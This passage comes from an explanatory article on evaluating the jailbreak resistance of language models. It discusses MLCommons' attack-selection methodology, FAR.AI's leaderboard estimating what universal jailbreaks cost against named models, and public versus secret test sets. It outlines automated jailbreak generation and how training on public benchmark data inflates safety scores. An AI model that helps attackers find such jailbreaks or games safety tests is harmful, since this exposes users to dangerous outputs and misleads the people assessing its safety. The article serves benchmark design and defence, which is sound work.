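The choice of tactics matters just as much. Every tactic counts equally in the score, although two did the most damage and tactic 19 had almost no effect. Adding five more tactics as weak as tactic 19 would therefore make all the models look safer. In the image trial, one tactic always worked against one model and never against another, so a test with only that tactic would have put those two models at opposite ends of the ranking. Goel and colleagues also conclude that the results depend critically on which tactics the benchmark includes.

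MLCommons has since worked on that choice. In February it published version 0.7, a method for selecting attacks, and stressed that it was not a new benchmark (MLCommons, 2026). *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks by how they manipulate the model and requires every prompt to belong to exactly one category. OWASP's lists have no such rule. Overlap does little harm in a list meant to remind people of risks, but a benchmark needs separate categories so that readers can tell how much each kind of attack counts toward the total. Maple and colleagues also point out that without a fixed structure, a better score may just reflect a change in the attacks.

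Version 1.0 was due in early 2026, but in June MLCommons still listed the draft. The published results therefore cover open models from the summer of 2025. They would also be little help in choosing a mail assistant, because the method does not test long conversations or instructions hidden in outside material, such as a stranger's e-mail.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes a newer benchmark that avoids the choice between one attempt and fifty by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend. In July 2026, the team tested four leading models under identical conditions, using an automated toolkit that combined the building blocks of known jailbreaks into several hundred thousand prompts. They looked for a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful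 requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking, and estimated the cost of finding it.

A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

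Cost is a sensible unit because it rises with the number of attempts an attacker needs. If an attempt costs 10 cents and works 2% of the time, the attacker needs 50 attempts on average and spends $5. The judge errors described above also could not easily explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. But the prices apply to FAR.AI's toolkit, and a skilled attacker could pay less. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI therefore calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The ranking also concerns dangerous knowledge, so it does not show which of the four models would be safest inside a mail assistant.

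### Should the test be public or secret?

Anyone can check a public test. RobustBench uses public photographs and public attack code, and its maintainers rerun the evaluation instead of relying on the developers' figures. But developers can also prepare for a public test. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team that runs the same benchmark on two versions of a system without knowing that the developers trained the second version on the benchmark's data. The score goes up, but it no longer measures what it did before. This can happen by accident, because public test questions can easily end up in a large collection of training text.

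When a test is secret, the public has to trust whoever runs it. MLCommons does not disclose its attacks, the papers they come from, or the names of the models. It has good reason for this secrecy, since the attacks might work on products that people are using. But nobody outside MLCommons can check whether the tactics include several versions of the same trick, which would matter a great deal because a few tactics have so much influence on the score.

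The attacks are also hard to keep secret. MLCommons privately describes them to the owners of the models it has tested, as security researchers normally do with new flaws. Those owners can then prepare for the next round, which gives them an advantage over newcomers. If a model runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier also receives all the test prompts and could find them in its logs.

The October 2025 draft kept its attacks secret but took its 1,200 plain requests from a published set. A developer could train a model to refuse exactly those requests, which would raise its score before the attacks but perhaps not after them. That would widen the resilience gap, so the developer would gain nothing on that measure.

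A better arrangement is to draw two sets of test cases in the same way, publish one and keep the other secret. MLCommons does this for its general safety benchmark, with a practice set for developers and a hidden set for official results. If a model gives 98% safe answers on the public set and 85% on the secret one, its developer has probably trained it on the public set, whether on purpose or not. An independent auditor could inspect the secret set, and the publisher could release it once a new one is ready, so that outsiders can check old results. This method tests only fixed attacks, so it does not show how a model would fare against someone who studies its defences first.

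An employer choosing between two mail assistants now would do best to run its own comparison. It can put both through the mail-assistant test described earlier, with the same e-mails, permissions and number of attempts, and then pay a tester to attack each one freely for the same number of days. What the tester learns from the first assistant will help with the second, so the comparison would be fairer with two testers who start with different assistants.
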